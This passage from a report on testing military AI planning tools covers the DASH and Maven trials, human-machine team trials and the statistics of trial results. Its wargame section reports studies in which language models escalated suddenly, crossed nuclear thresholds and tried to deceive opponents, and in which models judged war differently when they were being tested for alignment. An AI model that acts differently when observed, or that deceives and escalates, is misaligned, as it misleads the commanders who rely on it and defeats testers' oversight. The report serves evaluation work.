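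The simulation only partly included weather, the weakness General Claude had just described. Staff added it by hand, announcing that an airfield had closed or a flight was late. This tests whether a crew can change its plan after hearing about a storm, but not whether the software checks that a sensor can see through cloud. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, the commander of the host squadron calls weather a key part of DASH 3, but Ohlund told Henley that it was not a primary focus.

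The published figures also leave out how good the plans were after people had worked on them. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the participants, described some of the machine's answers as "about 80% solutions" and a solid starting point. The team may have done better than the machine alone if operators turned most of those answers into complete plans, or worse if their changes damaged good plans.

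The experiment gives good evidence that prepared software can beat hurried people at planning unfamiliar operations, but weaker evidence about an experienced crew doing its normal job. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three of the steps. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes how one program recommended actions against a target, a second ranked the weapons or other means for each action, and a third added the support each would need. Different companies wrote the programs, which exchanged data through software from the Air Force Research Laboratory. Space Force members took part alongside Air Force crews.

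Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one assignment the week before and could now complete five or six in that time. This is one team's impression after a week's practice. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that analysis was still under way but that early trends showed much faster decisions.

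Errors add up along such a chain, as they did over the battalion's twenty steps to the bridge. If each of the three programs is independently right 90% of the time, all three are right only 73% of the time. A later program might catch an earlier one's mistake or build on it, so the Air Force has to test the whole chain.

Another round in July put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the organisers changed the rules of engagement during play, ran the crews with and without the companies' tools, and gave crews and programmers measurements after each trial. Ohlund said that the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems test command better than matching a missile to a target, but are harder to mark. Henley's accounts of the two 2026 rounds contain no error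 rates, so the public evidence on accuracy still comes from 2025.

Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, has argued for keeping early uses of AI narrow. People then have a sense of what the result should look like and can check the machine's work, he told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*). His advice is harder to follow with a chain of three programs, because the operator may see only the last one's answer.

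### NATO's trials of Maven

NATO tried out its version of Maven in exercises for its headquarters staffs. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* calls the system's use in Steadfast Duel 2025 a crucial step towards full operational capability. The larger trial, Steadfast Deterrence, ended on 13 May 2026 after nine days. The Centre's *Exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026 concludes* (2026) reports that about 8,000 staff took part and that all Allied Command Operations headquarters were by then using Maven.

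Maven reached full technical operational capability on 22 June. The Joint Warfare Centre posted the news on 12 August, which may be why some people date the milestone to August.

An exercise of that size can show whether the system can handle thousands of users and whether headquarters can share data through it. But NATO's announcements don't compare the results with those of staffs working without Maven or count the errors that people or the software made, though unpublished evaluations may do both. The announcements are therefore much stronger evidence that Maven works as an alliance-wide computer system than that it improves decisions.

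Maven automated some of the simulated enemy's responses, which saved the organisers work. But a staff may find an enemy easier to understand if the same software generates the enemy's moves and helps the staff interpret them. A trial should therefore include opponents who work without Maven and try to fool it.

Some of NATO's claims would be simple to test. In SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, who heads AI for NATO's Maven team, says that a country can tag an image "not for targeting" and the software will keep it out of the targeting process. Testers could give the software several hundred tagged images, some cropped, copied or quoted in a report, and check whether any appear on a target list.

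### Language models in crisis games

Experts can usually tell whether an aircraft has enough fuel to reach its target, but they disagree much more about how to respond to a blockade. Researchers therefore compare language models' choices in such a crisis with people's. These comparisons are becoming more pressing. According to *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026), a senior Air Force official said on 30 November that AI will transform military wargames.

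The best-known comparison is now mainly of historical interest. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play through a fictional US-China crisis and OpenAI's models simulate teams of players in the same crisis. The models agreed with the experts on many broad choices but differed on particular actions. Later papers have sometimes stated this finding more strongly than the original did. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, summarises it as models being significantly more aggressive than people. The original wording, quoted in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), is that the models' responses "can be more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario".

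In another early experiment, five models ran imaginary countries through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to war. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all five were prone to sudden escalation. The same paper describes a test of seven models on 400 scenarios. A small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models were most aggressive when they played the United States. The choice of model and role can therefore affect escalation as much as the decision to use a model at all.

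Payne tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in simulated nuclear crises totaling more than 300 turns. The models reasoned about what their opponents believed and tried to deceive them. All three readily crossed the nuclear threshold. But the models played one another, so their choices can't be compared with those of experts in the same game. People, too, may use nuclear weapons more freely in a game than they would in office.

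Several other papers examine why a result from one situation may not hold in another. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* examines whether prompts in another language can make a model more restrained. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports the effect named in its title. If a headquarters' own model shows the same effect, testers should make their problems look like ordinary work. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) scores models on legal risk and moral harm. A headquarters also needs those scores because a model could avoid escalating a war and still recommend an unlawful strike.

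None of these games can produce an error rate as DASH could, because a model that disagrees with the experts may be right. They are better at showing a model's tendencies. A commander who knows that a model gives aggressive answers when a scenario is reworded can have the staff ask it each important question in three different wordings, and examine the problem more closely if the answers differ.

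### Testing people, machine and team

Suppose the brigade wants software to plan convoy routes, with a transport officer approving each plan. It should test the officers alone, the software alone, and the officers with the software. It needs the first test to tell whether the software is worth having, and the second to tell whether the officers add anything.

A good machine and a competent officer may not make a good team. Suppose that for 100 problems, the software produces 90 good plans and an officer working alone produces 70. When they work together, the officer overrules the software 20 times, rejecting 6 of its 10 bad plans but also 14 of its good ones. If 70% of the officer's replacement plans are good, the team ends up with 90 good plans (76 from the software and 14 from the officer), the same as the software alone, and takes longer. If the officer rejects the same 6 bad plans but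 only 4 good ones, the team ends up with 93 good plans (86 from the software and 7 from the officer).

Experiments with teams give further reasons to measure this directly. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), all-human teams outperformed teams with a supposed AI member, although a human expert was secretly controlling the "AI". The gap was not significant on easy tasks and was largest on hard ones. This suggests that people may coordinate worse with a capable teammate when they think it is a machine, though the experiment cannot show how well a real AI would do. People may also refuse a machine's help. The War Zone describes an earlier US military test in which a pilot switched off an AI cockpit assistant, convinced that it was dangerous.

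Training also affects how a team performs in a test. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) divided 60 people into three groups for a simulated reconnaissance mission. One group read about their AI teammate, one practised with it, and one got no introduction. Those who read about it adopted good team strategies fastest, but became so cautious that they missed high scores. Those who practised took more risks and understood less well how the software worked. The brigade should therefore train its officers for the trial as it will for real operations, ideally with both reading and practice.

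Half the officers should start with the software and half without it, to avoid a practice effect like the one in DASH 1. All three groups should face equally hard problems that neither the officers nor the programmers have seen. Officers who don't know where a plan came from should grade it. Before the trial, the brigade should decide which results would make it reject the software.

### Faults to build into the trial

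A trial in good conditions mostly measures speed. The brigade learns more by introducing the kinds of faults it expects in war and measuring how long the team takes to notice them.

| Fault | How the testers create it | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Stale data | Lower a bridge's real load limit after a flood, but leave the old figure in the database | How often someone catches it before a lorry reaches the bridge |
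| Missing data | Switch off the weather feed without telling anyone | Whether the software reports the gap or plans as if the sky were clear |
| Broken link | Cut contact with the lorries for ten minutes, then for two hours | Whether the lorries follow their fallback rules, and how long staff take to find them |
| Adapting enemy | Let an opposing team study the first convoys and then choose where to jam, ambush or plant false reports | How much performance drops, and whether it recovers by the fourth or fifth convoy |
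| Lost staff | Remove the transport officer halfway through | Whether the successor can take over with the codes and plan available |
| Loss of the software | Turn it off during a busy hour | Whether the staff can still plan a convoy by hand |

The opposing team must be free to win. If it wins and the organisers restart play, as happened in Millennium Challenge 2002, they should record the defeat as a result and score the restarted game separately.

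Testers should also record good plans that the officers rejected, since an officer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

Test results should include recovery time because one bad plan can cancel the time saved by many quick ones. In DASH 3, the tools cut planning from about 19 minutes to under one, saving roughly 18 minutes a plan. Suppose one plan in 20 sends a convoy down an impassable road that people working alone would have avoided, and correcting the mistake takes six hours. The average delay is then also 18 minutes a plan (360 ÷ 20), so the software saves no time. If the team notices the mistake early and recovers in one hour, the average delay falls to 3 minutes and the software saves about 15 minutes a plan.

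### What 30 successes in 30 trials show

Even if the team passes 30 trials out of 30, the brigade can't conclude that the system hardly ever fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 30 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. That chance is about 4% for a failure rate of 10%, and about 21% for a rate of 5%. A system that fails once in 20 uses would therefore pass this test about one time in five.

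After 30 trials without a failure, statisticians usually set the upper limit on the failure rate at the value that would produce a perfect score only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* = 9.5%. They call this an upper limit with 95% confidence because a limit calculated this way falls below the true rate in no more than 5% of tests. The true rate may be far lower, but 30 trials are too few to show that. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation, in this case 10%.

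| Result | Highest failure rate still allowed, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 successes in 30 trials | 9.5% |
| 29 successes in 30 trials | About 15% |
| 299 successes in 299 trials | 1% |
| About 3,000 successes in as many trials | 0.1% |

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running three scenarios ten times each may be worth little more than three trials, and three successes in three trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%. Likewise, the 6,000 solutions in DASH 2 covered only about 20 problems, so even a tool that had solved all 20 could have a failure rate of up to 14% on new ones.

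Each important condition needs enough trials too. If only 5 of the 30 trials included a broken link, a perfect score is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 45% when links break.

The brigade can't put its officers through 3,000 trials, but it can run the software alone on thousands of simulated convoys overnight. It can then use the officers' limited time for a random sample of ordinary problems and for the kinds of problem the software got wrong. It should report the results of the two sets separately, because the failure rate on hard cases will be higher than the rate in daily use.

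### Retesting after updates

A test result applies to the version the brigade tested. NATO's Maven can run models from several suppliers, including France's Mistral and America's Meta. In *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, Rozouvan (2026) reports that its developers deployed more than 50 applications on it in 2025. The team told SIGNAL Media that it reaches milestones in days to weeks, rather than the years older projects took, and that NATO controls all software updates. Fast updates let the team fix faults quickly, but they can also make evidence from a May exercise out of date by July. Control over updates at least lets NATO test each one before its staffs receive it.

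In 2019 Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed that an update that makes an AI more accurate overall can still reduce a team's performance if it introduces errors in cases where people have learned to trust the AI. Suppose the old convoy software was always right about bridges but often wrong about mud, so the transport officer checked only the mud. If the new version is much better on mud but slightly worse on bridges, the officer may keep checking only the mud and miss the new errors about bridges.

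After every update, the brigade can automatically rerun the software on a secret set of old problems and some new ones, so that the programmers cannot simply tune it to the test. If the new version makes mistakes that the old one did not, officers should repeat the team trials for those kinds of problem before anyone uses it. They should also repeat trials after a change to the display, the data sources or the instructions given to a language model, because each can alter what the team does even when the model stays the same. The brigade should keep the previous version ready to reinstall and practise switching back to it.
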